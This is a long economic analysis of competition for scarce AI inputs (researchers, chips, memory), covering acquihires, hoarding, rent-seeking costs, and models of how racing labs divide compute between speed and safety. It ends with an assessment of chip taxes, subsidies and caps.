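| 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | $620 million licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue | Nearly the whole team |
| 2024 | Amazon, Adept | About $330 million licence | Founders and core staff |
| 2024 | Google, Character.AI | $2.7 billion licence | Two founders |
| 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | $14.3 billion for 49 per cent | Chief executive and key staff |
| 2025 | Google, Windsurf | About $2.4 billion, including a licence | Core team |
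| 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | $17 billion to $20 billion licence | Chief executive, chief operating officer and others |

These sums paid for more than people. Meta also received nearly half of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Nvidia also received a chip design. Not all the money goes to researchers, because a licence fee belongs to the start-up, and preferred shareholders usually have first claim on it. At Inflection, early investors got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in, while ordinary employees' options were worth almost nothing, according to an analysis by the investment firm Founder Collective that 宁 cites. In an acquihire, investors can therefore collect much of the rent from scarce talent.

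Google's return on its Character.AI deal was short-lived. Noam Shazeer, one of the two founders it brought back, became a co-leader of its Gemini models, so Google plainly wanted his work. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. 宁 treats the bankruptcy as what happens to a start-up that has lost its core, but the company had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and it kept operating for two years after its founders left.

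Meta's stake in Scale AI affected its rivals' supplies. Google, a major customer, dropped a partnership worth about $200 million after the deal (Buntz, 2025, *Google abandons $200M Scale AI partnership after Meta’s $14.3B stake*). But Google chose to leave, probably because it didn't want a company half-owned by a competitor to handle its data. If Meta had wanted to shut Google out, the stake would have been an expensive way to do it, since Google could turn to other data suppliers and Scale lost the business.

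Nvidia's deal with Groq raises a different suspicion, that Nvidia wanted to remove a competitor, because Groq's chips compete with its own. Buying out a competitor can protect a monopoly margin even if the buyer doesn't want its staff. But Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced a $350 million funding round in which Nvidia planned to take part, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*.

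None of the six deals went through the full advance review that American law requires for large mergers. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal to avoid that review. People familiar with the inquiry told reporters that the department might impose a fine but would probably not undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. Nvidia defends the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. The Federal Trade Commission, the other American antitrust agency, said in January 2026 that it was examining such deals generally. Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team as a merger but allowed it.

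The European Commission has gone further in its draft merger guidelines of April 2026, which include a safe harbour for purchases of small innovative companies. The safe harbour doesn't apply if the buyer is the largest firm in the market or a "gatekeeper", the European Union's legal term for the biggest online platforms (National Law Review, *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*). That exclusion fits Benkert and colleagues' finding that dominant firms are the most likely to hoard. But Maggiolino (2026), in *Winning the Next Round*, argues that merger law should act only where concentration weakens rivalry, and should not try to equalise firms' capacity to innovate the way basketball's salary cap does for teams.

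### Chips and memory held in reserve

Advance orders for hardware can also leave less for competitors, but they are a less effective way to deny a rival resources than hiring its researchers. Only the rival loses a researcher who is hired away, while the loss of chips is spread across all the other buyers, most of whom are not in the race.

Suppose a lab buys 100,000 accelerators that it doesn't need, at $37,000 each. If total output is fixed and the other buyers cut back in proportion, a rival that would have had 10 per cent of the supply loses 10,000 chips. The lab has spent $3.7 billion, or $370,000 for each chip denied to the rival. If factories can increase output, with an elasticity of supply of 3, and other buyers cut their purchases by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, the rival loses only about 2,500 chips, and each chip denied costs the lab almost $1.5 million.

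The lab could recover some of this by renting out the spare chips, but the more it rents out, the less capacity it denies to rivals. By the logic of Benkert and colleagues, idle hardware should also be rare, because if a rival can use it better, both sides gain from a deal. Google has behaved this way, supplying TPUs to Anthropic even though the two compete.

High-bandwidth memory is a better candidate for denial, meaning buying supply to keep it from competitors, because four chip designers use about nine tenths of it. Nearly every unit that Nvidia reserves is one that Google, AMD or Amazon can't have. But Nvidia's supply commitments for its next fiscal year roughly match what it would spend on production to meet its sales forecast. If Nvidia were buying mainly to keep supply from competitors, it would have ordered more than it could use.

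The most prominent accusation of hoarding concerned OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced plans with Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the largest memory makers, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month. Press estimates put this at up to 40 per cent of the world's output of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Some hardware commentators saw an attempt to lock up memory that competitors needed. The innocent explanation is that OpenAI was planning enormous data centres and feared a shortage, which did arrive. The figure was also a target for future production, not a purchase of existing stock, so it can't establish a motive by itself.

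Prepaying for hardware is costly even for rich companies. Tencent's capital spending rose 176 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to 52.8 billion yuan (about $7.3 billion), and its free cash flow turned negative for the first time in years. Tencent said that its free cash flow would have stayed positive without prepayments for computing power. A buyer that expects a shortage has good reason to prepay anyway, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone.

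Contract terms would be more revealing than order sizes. A clause that stops a supplier from selling to others, like the ones Alcoa allegedly paid power companies to sign, would be strong evidence of denial. So would a buyer storing finished chips for months when it had the power and buildings to run them.

### Telling denial from ordinary hiring

Many people in the industry describe hiring in terms that suggest denial, meaning that companies hire people to keep them from competitors. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, a recruiter says that big companies pay a premium to secure talent "before a competitor does". But anyone buying something scarce has to buy it before others do, even if they don't care whether others get it. 宁 argues that labs set pay by what they would lose if a competitor took the person, citing the cost of failed training runs.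 A lab with no competitors would value avoiding a failed run just as much, so the argument explains high pay without showing that any of it is for denial.

Job offers would be a better test of whether labs hire partly to weaken rivals. If they do, a lab should offer more to a researcher at a rival lab than to an equally good one at a university or bank. In the simple model with two equal labs, it would offer twice as much. The comparison would have to allow for the secrets a rival's employee brings and the shares she gives up by leaving. Labs have the data for this comparison but don't publish it.

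Idle staff would be stronger evidence, and non-compete agreements, which bar people from joining a competitor for some time after they leave, have left some staff idle. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year and paying them during that time. A lab that pays a researcher $1 million to stay at home for a year is paying to hold rivals back, since it gets nothing in return except her absence from them. It may care more about denying them her knowledge than her labour, since much of what she knows about training models will be out of date when she returns to work.

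DeepMind has also tried to keep knowledge from rivals by delaying some strategically sensitive papers for six months. Zeki's founder told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who want to publish.

### Agreements that hold pay down

The example of two equal labs showed that labs could save a lot by agreeing not to bid for each other's staff. Silicon Valley companies have tried this. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled and promised to stop. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a class action on behalf of about 64,000 workers, or roughly $6,500 each before legal fees.

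American antitrust agencies regard a no-poach agreement as illegal in itself unless it is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. Since 2016 the Justice Department has treated such agreements as possible crimes, though it lost the first no-poach cases it took to trial. Europe has begun to enforce the same rule. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included a promise not to poach each other's staff. Antitrust law exempts collective bargaining, so American sports leagues can cap pay by negotiating the caps with players' unions, but AI researchers have no such union.

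Non-competes are contracts between an employer and its own staff, so different rules apply. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872, which helps explain how Metz could change labs so often. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable, so a lab can use one to keep a researcher in London from joining a rival, which it can't do in San Francisco.

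Labs in California have to rely on money instead. They use unvested shares, and some contracts with very large signing bonuses reportedly require the researcher to repay part of the bonus if she leaves early. These terms help labs retain researchers without an agreement between employers, but they tend to raise pay, because a rival has to cover what the researcher would lose.

An acquihire can lower pay without any agreement between employers. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, cited by Benkert and colleagues, show that buying a start-up may remove the employer most likely to bid for the same workers. If a team's skills are valuable to only two companies and one buys the other, the team has no competing offer to bargain with. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Merger Guidelines Signal An Evolution In EU Merger Control*, the Commission's draft guidelines would let it consider such harm to wages when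 it reviews a merger. The risk is small for star AI researchers while several labs are bidding for them, but more serious for specialists whose work only one or two companies need.

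## Whether money paid to suppliers is wasted

If a lab buys the only other company that would bid for a team, the team earns less and the lab saves the difference. The same people do the same work, so society is no poorer. Society is also no poorer when bidding raises pay. If a researcher's pay rises from $1 million to $10 million, her employer loses $9 million and she gains it. Economists call this a transfer. Spending is a social cost only when it pays for something that could have been used for something else, such as the silicon in a new chip or the time of the people who build a factory.

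### Costs and transfers in a $100 billion race

Suppose labs spend $100 billion on chips and suppliers keep 1/(1+ε) of it as rent, where ε is the elasticity of supply. When ε is 0, assume the chips already exist and nobody outside the race wants them.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the labs pay | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Real resources used | none | $50 billion |
| Transfer to suppliers | $100 billion | $50 billion |

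If supply were perfectly elastic, as Posner assumes, the whole $100 billion would be a social cost. Scarcity therefore lowers the cost of a race to society but not to the racers.

Posner used similar reasoning to defend auctions. At the time, American regulators gave each television licence to the applicant who made the best case at a formal hearing, so applicants spent heavily on making their cases. An auction would replace that spending with a payment to the public. Bidding for scarce chips is similar, except that the sellers get the money. Posner warned that applicants might instead spend real resources on rigging the auction. When Nvidia rations its chips, buyers are similarly tempted to spend resources on getting a place near the front of the queue.

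A social cost is not necessarily waste, since the bricks used to build a hospital are a social cost too. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, stresses that the theory is not a criticism of competition that creates new products. If $50 billion of real resources produces AI research worth $70 billion to the public, society is $20 billion better off. The simple contest model leaves out this benefit because its prize is the same size however much research the labs do.

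### Buyers who go without

The ε = 0 column is too optimistic if buyers other than the labs also want the chips. In the earlier example with output fixed at 4 million accelerators, the labs' extra $100 billion raised the price from $50,000 to $75,000 and all went to the sellers.

The other buyers still spent $100 billion but got 667,000 fewer chips. Each of those chips was worth between $50,000 and $75,000 to the buyer who lost it. Adding up the values along their demand curve gives

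$100 billion × ln(1.5) ≈ $41 billion

That is a real loss to society, although no company paid for it. It has to be weighed against what the labs achieve with the extra chips.

Memory is the clearest current example of AI demand displacing other uses. Micron says a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more for accelerators leaves much less for phones and computers. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets. The same month Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap computers for schools and hobbyists, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 and said the cause was competition with AI for memory production. Both changes reflect AI demand as a whole, and the race accounts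 for only part of that demand.

Universities buying accelerators have lost less than this might suggest. If research at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI adds about 5 per cent to chip prices, as it would with an ε of 3, a university with $10 million to spend loses about $500,000 worth of chips. But the price of a unit of computing power more than halved between 2023 and 2025, so the same budget bought over twice as much computing power in 2025 as in 2023.

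Universities are more exposed to competition for people, as companies without federal money were in Goolsbee's research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities then founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. Those departures came before the largest pay packages, so the study shows that the harm is possible but not how large it is today.

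Salaries also don't reliably measure what society loses when many people change occupations at once. Cowen and Tabarrok, in *The Opportunity Costs of Rent Seeking*, explain this with thieves who become plumbers. If one thief switches, the price of plumbing hardly changes, and customers pay him about what his work is worth. If thousands switch, plumbing becomes cheaper and customers gain as well. They conclude that society loses more from theft than the market value of the thieves' time, because it also loses the benefit of cheaper plumbing.

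Suppose that AI labs hire 1,000 physicists from universities. The first does work worth her salary of $200,000 a year. Each departure makes the remaining physicists' work more valuable, until the thousandth does work worth $300,000. Universities then lose about $250 million of work a year. Multiplying the number of physicists by their salary gives too low an estimate at the old salary ($200 million) and too high an estimate at a new salary of $300,000 ($300 million). Cowen and Tabarrok's correction is always upwards because they assume that thieves would earn as much from plumbing as from theft, even after thousands of them had switched.

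Their other point doesn't depend on that assumption. In an economy with 200 small industries that each waste some resources on rent seeking, ending the waste in any one of them would bring consumers no noticeable gain, but ending it in all of them would. Someone who judged each case separately would therefore tolerate too much waste. Likewise, each lab that hires 20 physicists does little visible harm to physics, even if the labs together do a lot.

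### Competing to be the one who gets paid

A bribe looks like a pure transfer, since the official gains what the briber loses, and Tollison says it is technically not a cost of rent seeking. Posner disagreed, because people will spend time and money trying to become officials if officials can collect bribes. Tollison accepts a version of this argument when he notes that overpaid government jobs attract queues of applicants.

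High pay in AI research could have the same effect. Suppose that 1,000 research posts will each pay $10 million more over a career than the holder could earn elsewhere, and that 20,000 students have an equal chance of getting one. Each student should be willing to give up to $500,000 in fees, lost earnings and effort. If they all give up that much, they use up $10 billion, the entire rent.

The actual figure should be much lower. Some students know they are more gifted than others, and the rest have less reason to try. Most of those who fail will also have learned something useful, just as children who dream of playing professional basketball, in Tollison's example, at least get exercise and fun. The training can also increase the number of people able to do the research, whereas more applicants for a corrupt official's job don't create more officials. But if the supply of top researchers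 depends mainly on rare natural ability, much of the extra effort only decides who gets the posts.

Chip start-ups compete for rents too. An investor who thinks a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of a $20 billion deal, about what Nvidia reportedly paid Groq, can justify putting nearly $2 billion into it. Nine out of ten such investments will fail, and the money pays engineers who could have done other work.

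Whether the public benefits from this depends on where the shortage is. A new chip design that works can reduce Nvidia's monopoly margin, and it adds to the supply of chips if packaging and memory plants have spare capacity. If those plants are full, the start-up only takes capacity from another designer, unless its chips do more with the same parts. A start-up that adds packaging capacity would then do more good than one that designs another accelerator.

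### Rent that returns to the race

A transfer to suppliers can become a social cost later, depending on how they use their rent. On 25 October 2026, Nvidia held $109.7 billion of investments in other companies, with $44.2 billion in listed companies and $65.5 billion mainly in private ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business* (2026). The private holdings had been worth $22 billion in January, and part of the rise came from higher valuations.

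UA.News' *Value of Nvidia’s stakes in private companies rises to $65.5 billion* reports that Nvidia bought $58 billion of shares in the first nine months of its fiscal year, up from $5 billion in the same period a year earlier. Nvidia has backed nearly 350 start-ups in about three years, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s web of AI bets* also lists xAI, the French developer Mistral, and companies such as CoreWeave that rent out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's computing capacity if no other customer takes it.

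Suppose ε is 1, so that suppliers keep half of what the labs spend. If they invest all of that rent in labs, and the labs spend it on more chips, then $100 billion of race spending uses $50 billion of real resources at first, then another $25 billion, then $12.5 billion, and so on until the whole $100 billion has gone into making chips, as Posner assumed. If suppliers reinvest only a fifth of their rent, the real resources used total about $56 billion. In the latest quarter Nvidia bought $16 billion of shares, about a fifth of its operating income, and not all of that went to companies in the race.

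This arithmetic holds only if the labs wouldn't have spent the money otherwise. In the contest model, a lab's spending depends on the prize, not on who finances it, so Nvidia's investment in a well-funded lab would only replace another investor's. Nvidia's money adds more to total spending if it brings in a lab that couldn't have raised enough elsewhere. With a prize of $200 billion, a third equal lab raises total spending from $100 billion to $133 billion. Nvidia would receive much of the extra $33 billion, so it has a motive to finance new labs even if it expects only an ordinary return on their shares.

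Jensen Huang defended Nvidia's investments by arguing that leading labs are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars to get started. In August 2026, Nvidia said that a single lab had been driving the expansion a year earlier, and described "a golden age of new AI labs and startups". This is consistent with Nvidia's money bringing new labs into the race, but a boom would also produce new labs without that money.

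Investors disagree about what would happen if Nvidia stopped investing in other companies. It took part in 105 funding rounds in 2026, often as the largest investor, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones en empresas* (2026). One venture capitalist said traditional funds might pause deals without Nvidia's backing. Others expect Google, Amazon, Microsoft or AMD to take over part of its role, though another investor doubted they would finance companies with no revenue, as Nvidia did. Colette Kress has said Nvidia will assess future investments rigorously as the market matures. The largest labs can now raise money on the stock market, so a cut in Nvidia's investment would probably affect younger labs most.

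Critics call these deals circular because some of the money returns to Nvidia as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, the chips cost Nvidia about $2.5 billion to supply, and Nvidia ends up with $10 billion of shares in the lab. No outside money has reached Nvidia, so its rent is in the form of those shares. If the lab loses the race, Nvidia's shareholders lose most of that rent.

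Researchers can also take rent they earned at one lab into another. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and others later founded Thinking Machines. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection, which builds open models. UA.News lists all three companies among Nvidia's investments.

The founders' wealth probably mattered less than their reputations, which let them raise other people's money. If Anthropic's staff put 1 per cent of their $119 billion in paper gains into new labs, the money would pay for several small research teams but would cover Anthropic's compute bill for only about eleven days. Employees who leave to start a company also give up their unvested shares, so the promise of future rent makes founding a lab more expensive.

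### Rent that pays for more supply

The same profits can also relieve the shortage that produced them. Suppose a memory maker builds a plant for $20 billion, and a shortage lets the plant earn $5 billion a year above its running costs for four years, until competitors catch up. The $5 billion looks like rent in any single year, but over the four years it only repays the cost of the plant. Some of the transfers in the table may therefore be payment for real resources that suppliers used earlier, as Marshall's point about factories implies.

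In a related argument, Posner said that the prospect of monopoly profit from a patent can attract resources to invention when a free market would supply too few. Something similar may be true of chip design, which is expensive and easier to copy than to invent.

To tell how much of the rent leads to more investment, we need to know how much less suppliers would invest if they earned less. Nvidia probably earns far more than it needs. In the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include its research on new chips. It could have collected much less rent and still paid for that research. Shareholders can invest the money elsewhere, so it isn't wasted, but it doesn't directly produce more chips.

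The case that the money isn't wasted is stronger for memory and packaging companies, which have to build expensive plants before they can sell more. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia may also put some of its profit into their expansion. Owners can't have built their existing plants in response to profits from a shortage they didn't expect, but those profits can persuade them that another plant would be worth building if they expect demand to last.

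High pay for star researchers has a weaker claim to expand supply, since the same money spent on beginners should add more researchers.

### Whose gains count

This accounting treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever receives it. Congleton (1988), in *Evaluating rent-seeking losses*, asked whether lobbyists' gains should count. Tollison reports his example of a company that takes a regulator to dinner in the hope of a favour. What the dinner is worth to the regulator has to be subtracted from the social cost, so if a $200 dinner is worth $120 to him, the social cost is $80. In the AI race, a losing lab's chips can still serve customers, and the value of that service should likewise be subtracted from the cost of the race.

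Congleton also made the opposite correction, as Cowen and Tabarrok describe. If resources come from an unusually profitable industry, their market price understates what society loses. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 at a drug company, but her work is worth $300,000 because the company's medicines sell for far more than they cost to make. When an AI lab hires her, society loses $300,000 of work, not $200,000.

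Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, takes the defence of lobbyists much further. Tullock had described a tax spent on tunnels to nowhere as pure waste, and Makovi replies that the construction workers don't see it as waste. He argues that economists can't call such spending a loss to society when some people gain from it, because that would mean weighing one person's gain against another's.

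Part of this argument confuses being paid with being better off. If a tunneller earns $50,000 and could have earned $48,000 building something useful, he gains $2,000. The other $48,000 paid for work that produced only a useless tunnel. The same goes for the engineers and silicon in the AI race, so paying suppliers does not make up for the resources used. Makovi's argument is stronger for rent, such as the tunneller's extra $2,000. Whether it matters that $50 billion has moved from a lab's investors to Nvidia's shareholders is a moral and political question.

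Better data could resolve many of the disagreements in this area, such as how much supply responds to price, what displaced engineers would have produced, and whether Nvidia's money brings in labs that would not otherwise exist, but not whether a shareholder's gain makes up for a school having to pay more for computers. Posner thought that monopoly had little effect on the distribution of wealth, because competing for a monopoly uses up its profits. Tollison answers that people with scarce talents, such as the best lawyers at regulatory hearings, still get richer. His answer applies more to AI when the supply of inputs is less elastic.

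The cost of the race also depends on which countries' gains are counted. Suppose that American labs spend $100 billion, of which $50 billion pays for real resources and $50 billion is rent. Suppose also that $20 billion of the rent goes to memory makers in South Korea and a foundry in Taiwan. For the world, the race costs $50 billion before counting any benefits from the research. An American official who counts only American gains would add the $20 billion of rent that goes abroad and put the cost at $70 billion.

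## What scarce inputs mean for the speed and safety of AI development

If factories can't make more chips, labs that all double their spending get no more chips than before. Rivalry can still speed up the development of stronger models, because labs can move chips to that work from making models safer or serving customers.

### How rivalry uses up safety

Suppose n labs share a fixed stock of K chips equally and use them only for speed or safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the chips used for speed. A catastrophe would destroy the prize for everyone, and the chance of avoiding one equals the fraction of all chips used for safety. If lab 1 uses x₁ chips for speed and all the labs together use S, lab 1's expected gain is

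V·(x₁/S)·(1 − S/K) = V·x₁/S − (V/K)·x₁

This is the original contest with V/K in place of the chip price, so the labs put (n − 1)/n of all chips into speed. With two labs, that is half the chips. With four labs sharing the same stock, it is three quarters, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The labs compete by giving up safety, as ordinary contestants compete by spending money. If two labs could agree to put only a tenth of their chips into speed, each one's expected gain would rise from 25 to 45 per cent of the prize.

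The numbers are only illustrative, but the published models contain the same mechanism. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, a firm that puts more of its resources into speed is more likely to build AGI first but has less left for safety. When a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. If Nvidia's investments bring new labs into the race, they can therefore make it more dangerous even if the supply of chips doesn't grow.

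The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. Above that number, a firm expects to lose by reaching AGI but races anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With many firms it also makes AGI more dangerous, but with few firms it can make AGI safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A chip shortage would therefore delay AGI in both cases, but with few firms it might make AGI more dangerous when it arrived. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Nobody can yet tell whether today's industry is above or below the critical number of firms that separates the two cases, since that requires reliable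 estimates of both the danger and the prize.

### Compute prices and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when compute becomes more expensive. Each lab in their model buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its safety is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster:

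performance = B·(performance compute)^β

safety = A·(safety compute)^α / performance^θ

Here A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, α and β measure how fast each improves with compute, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a lab doubles its compute for both kinds of work, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, those odds improve by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5.

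When the labs are identical, a higher compute price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Expensive compute therefore improves safety if danger grows quickly with capability, and reduces it if safety work benefits greatly from extra compute. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, but did not prove that they always hold. They also had little evidence on how extra compute affects real safety work.

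In the same analysis, a large enough compute subsidy to one lab makes disaster very unlikely, because that lab no longer has to worry about rivals and can be careful. A smaller subsidy to a lab that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often reduces safety, because the rival may cut corners to keep up.

Labs in this model can buy as much compute as they want at the price they face. A subsidy to one lab reduces its rival's chip purchases more when supply is fixed. In the usual example, two labs compete for a $200 billion prize and buy 2 million chips at $50,000 each. If the state pays half of lab 1's chip bill, lab 1 buys twice as many chips as lab 2. If sellers could supply any number at $50,000, lab 2 would buy 11 per cent fewer chips than before. With supply fixed, the price rises to about $66,700 and lab 2 buys a third fewer. The subsidy then costs the state $44 billion, and sellers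 collect an extra $33 billion.

### Racing with the chips a lab already has

Gan leaves out the chip market. Each lab's compute grows on a fixed schedule, and the lab chooses only what share of it to put into making models more capable, so it can't race by spending more. This makes the model useful for judging what happens when racing doesn't affect supply. Adding a lab increases total compute, though, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool.

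Gan calculates how much safer an extra month of delay must make the industry before a lab will accept it. He measures safety by cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk of catastrophe month by month. With three labs, the threshold is 8.3 per cent a month, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from impatience, since a lab prefers to be paid sooner.
- 0.50 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates.
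- 7.5 points come from the contest, since arriving earlier takes customers and profit from rivals.

If one rule bound all three labs, only the 0.25 points would remain. The labs would then cut capability research from 50 to 0.06 per cent of their compute. The dangerous stretch of development would last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. He also gives labs no income from serving customers, so they lose no revenue by moving compute to research, which makes racing look cheaper than it is. The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the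 common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, those shares fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

The models differ on whether one lab can slow its rivals by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure from rivals. The school's account adds that if one firm credibly promises to slow down, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, which achieves about a quarter of the safety gain from a rule for all three. Rivals may speed up slightly in response to a small cut if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

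Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, though audits might reduce the danger in other ways.

### Four policies in the two-lab model

How much a policy slows the race depends on whether it changes the number of chips or only who gets the money. Starting again from 2 million chips at $50,000, consider four policies:

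- The state pays 20 per cent of the price of every chip the labs buy.
- The state adds a 25 per cent tax to the sellers' price.
- The labs agree to spend a fifth less.
- The state limits the labs to 1.6 million chips in total, a fifth fewer than before.

The table compares a fixed supply with an elasticity of 3, the cautious estimate for chip packaging over a year. The amounts of money are the same at both elasticities.

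| Policy | Chips if ε = 0 | Chips if ε = 3 | Labs spend | Sellers receive | State gains or pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 million | 2.00 million | $100 billion | $100 billion | nothing |
| Subsidy | 2.00 million | 2.36 million | $100 billion | $125 billion | pays $25 billion |
| Tax | 2.00 million | 1.69 million | $100 billion | $80 billion | gains $20 billion |
| Spending agreement | 2.00 million | 1.69 million | $80 billion | $80 billion | nothing |
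| Cap on chips | 1.60 million | 1.60 million | $100 billion | $100 billion | nothing |

With a fixed supply, chip sellers capture the entire subsidy by raising their price to $62,500, and the labs still pay $50,000 after the state's contribution. As Romer explains in his discussion of research subsidies, any single firm can use a subsidy to hire more scientists, but all firms together can't hire more scientists than there are.

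A tax at rate t multiplies the sellers' price by (1+t)^(−1/(1+ε)) and the number of chips sold by (1+t)^(−ε/(1+ε)). If supply is fixed, a 25 per cent tax lowers the sellers' price to $40,000, so the labs pay $50,000 including tax and buy as many chips as before. With a supply elasticity (ε) of 3, the sellers' price falls only to $47,300, and the labs pay $59,100 and buy 15 per cent fewer chips.

Jensen and colleagues' result on expensive compute therefore doesn't apply to a chip tax when supply is fixed. The tax doesn't change the price labs pay, so they have no reason to change how they divide their compute, whatever the value of θ.

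A spending agreement affects sellers the same way the tax does, but the $20 billion stays with the labs instead of going to the state. It is also hard to sustain. If supply is fixed, the price falls to $40,000 while an extra chip is still worth $50,000 to either lab, so both will be tempted to spend more than they agreed to.

Only the cap reduces the number of chips at both elasticities. The labs bid the price up to $62,500 and spend as much as before. Chip makers may welcome the cap because they receive the same revenue for making fewer chips. At an elasticity of 3, their rent rises from $25 billion to about $44 billion. The state could collect most of that increase by auctioning permits to sell chips, like the auctions of television licences that Posner defended. It could also limit each lab to 800,000 chips, so that neither could gain by outbidding the other. The price would then fall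 to about $46,400, and the labs would keep the difference.

A policy's effect also depends on which buyers it covers. Suppose factories make 4 million chips, and the labs and other buyers each spend $100 billion on them. A 25 per cent tax on everyone leaves each group with 2 million chips. If only the labs pay the tax, about 220,000 chips they would otherwise have bought go to banks, universities and other buyers. This slows the race by cutting the labs' chip supply by 11 per cent, even though total production stays the same.

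Posner observed that a contest wastes fewer resources when the supply of its inputs is less elastic. A cap on supply has a similar effect, because once it binds, a larger prize raises only the price. But Posner's measure doesn't include danger. Two labs can hold the same number of chips as before, waste nothing on new factories, and still move those chips from safety work to speed.

### What current proposals assume

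In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes on computer equipment, tariffs or export fees on AI chips, and many taxes on data centres and AI companies. He names data-centre operators, importers and exporters as the companies that would pay chip taxes to the government, but if supply is fixed, chip makers would bear the cost through lower prices. Ramzanali wants AI taxes both to raise revenue and to discourage speculative investment. A chip tax raises revenue at any elasticity, but it can discourage investment only if supply responds to price.

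Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax committee from January 2027, has drafted a tax on data centres' gross revenue. The draft leaves the rate open, but companies that run the largest cloud services would pay more. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a rate of 10 per cent. If the tax left data centres with a tenth less of the labs' money, and chip sellers received a tenth less as a result, the labs would get 8 per cent fewer chips at a supply elasticity of 3 and no fewer if supply were fixed.

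The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* objects that even a low single-digit tax rate could push total taxes above 100 per cent of data centres' profits in some places. Operators could not pay that for long. They would have to charge customers more, pay less for chips and land, or stop building. Only stopping construction would necessarily leave the world with less computing power, unless operators built in another country instead.

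A narrower bill would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. This would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). That is about $3 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of the revenue Nvidia forecasts for its next fiscal year, so the bill would have little effect on chip purchases at any plausible elasticity.

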